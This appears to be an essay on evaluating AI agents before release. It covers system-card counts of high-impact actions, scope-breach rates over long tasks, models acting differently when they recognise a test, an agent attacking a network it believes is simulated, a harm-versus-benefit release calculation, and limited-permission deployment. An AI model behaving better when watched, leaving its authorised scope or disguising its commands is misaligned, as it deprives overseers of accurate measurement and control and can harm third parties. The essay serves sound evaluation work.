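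System cards can miss cases where a model shows too little initiative. Anthropic's count of surprising, high-impact actions by Claude models measured only excess, so a model that did nothing would have had a perfect score. The count is still useful because a few severe actions can matter more than many needless questions. Buyers would learn more if they could also see how often the same model failed to take a step that its user plainly wanted.

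The length of the test also matters. An agent with a 0.1% chance of leaving its authorised scope at each step will do so in about 2% of 20-step tests but about 63% of 1,000-step jobs, even though its disposition at each step is the same. OpenAI similarly reports that its long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and that existing evaluations had missed failures that appeared when staff began using the model.

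### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it works out that somebody is testing it. Imagine a model that leaves its scope in 1% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 60% of them, the measured rate will be

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

In real work, which the model rarely classifies as a test, the rate will be close to 10%. A newer version that recognised 90% of the tests would have a measured rate of 1.9%, which would look like a large improvement even if its behaviour in real work had not changed.

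An agent that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. If it believes a network is a simulation, it may attack a computer it would otherwise leave alone, and if that belief is wrong, the attack does real harm.

Under OpenAI's rule against both kinds of inconsistency, its models should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task shows signs of being a test. The October 2026 revision kept this rule at root level. Thezvi objects that the rule should cover all effects, since it makes little sense for an agent to take an accidental deletion seriously and treat a deliberate one as pretend.

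The rule is sensible, but developers can't tell from a test's overall result whether a model follows it. They need to compare how the model behaves in tests it recognises and in tests it doesn't, or add obvious signs of testing to some tasks and see whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't, recognising a test is harmless for that kind of task. Asking the model whether it suspected a test helps only if it answers honestly.

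### Deciding whether to release a model

These measurements must eventually inform decisions about who can use the model. Suppose an old model completes 80% of its tasks and a new one 90%, and each completed task is worth 10 units. The old model leaves its authorised scope on 0.1% of tasks and the new one on 1%. Replacing the old model gains an average of 1 unit per task, but also adds harm per task equal to 0.9% of the average harm from a breach. The new model is the better choice only if a breach causes less than about 111 units of harm on average, roughly the value of 11 completed tasks.

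That average is the hardest figure to estimate. Most breaches may involve only reading the wrong folder, while one in a thousand takes down another company's servers and does more harm than all the others combined. A test with a few hundred runs could easily miss such a breach. The developer also gets much of the benefit while strangers bear much of the harm, so a decision that is good for the developer may be bad overall.

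OpenAI faced a similar trade-off with its long-running model and paused staff access, even though the model was solving problems that earlier ones could not. A developer can also release a model with narrower permissions, for example as a collaborator whose work the user can take over at any point. This limits the damage a breach can do but doesn't change how often the model attempts one. It works best when the user can see what the model is doing, and much less well if the model disguises its commands.
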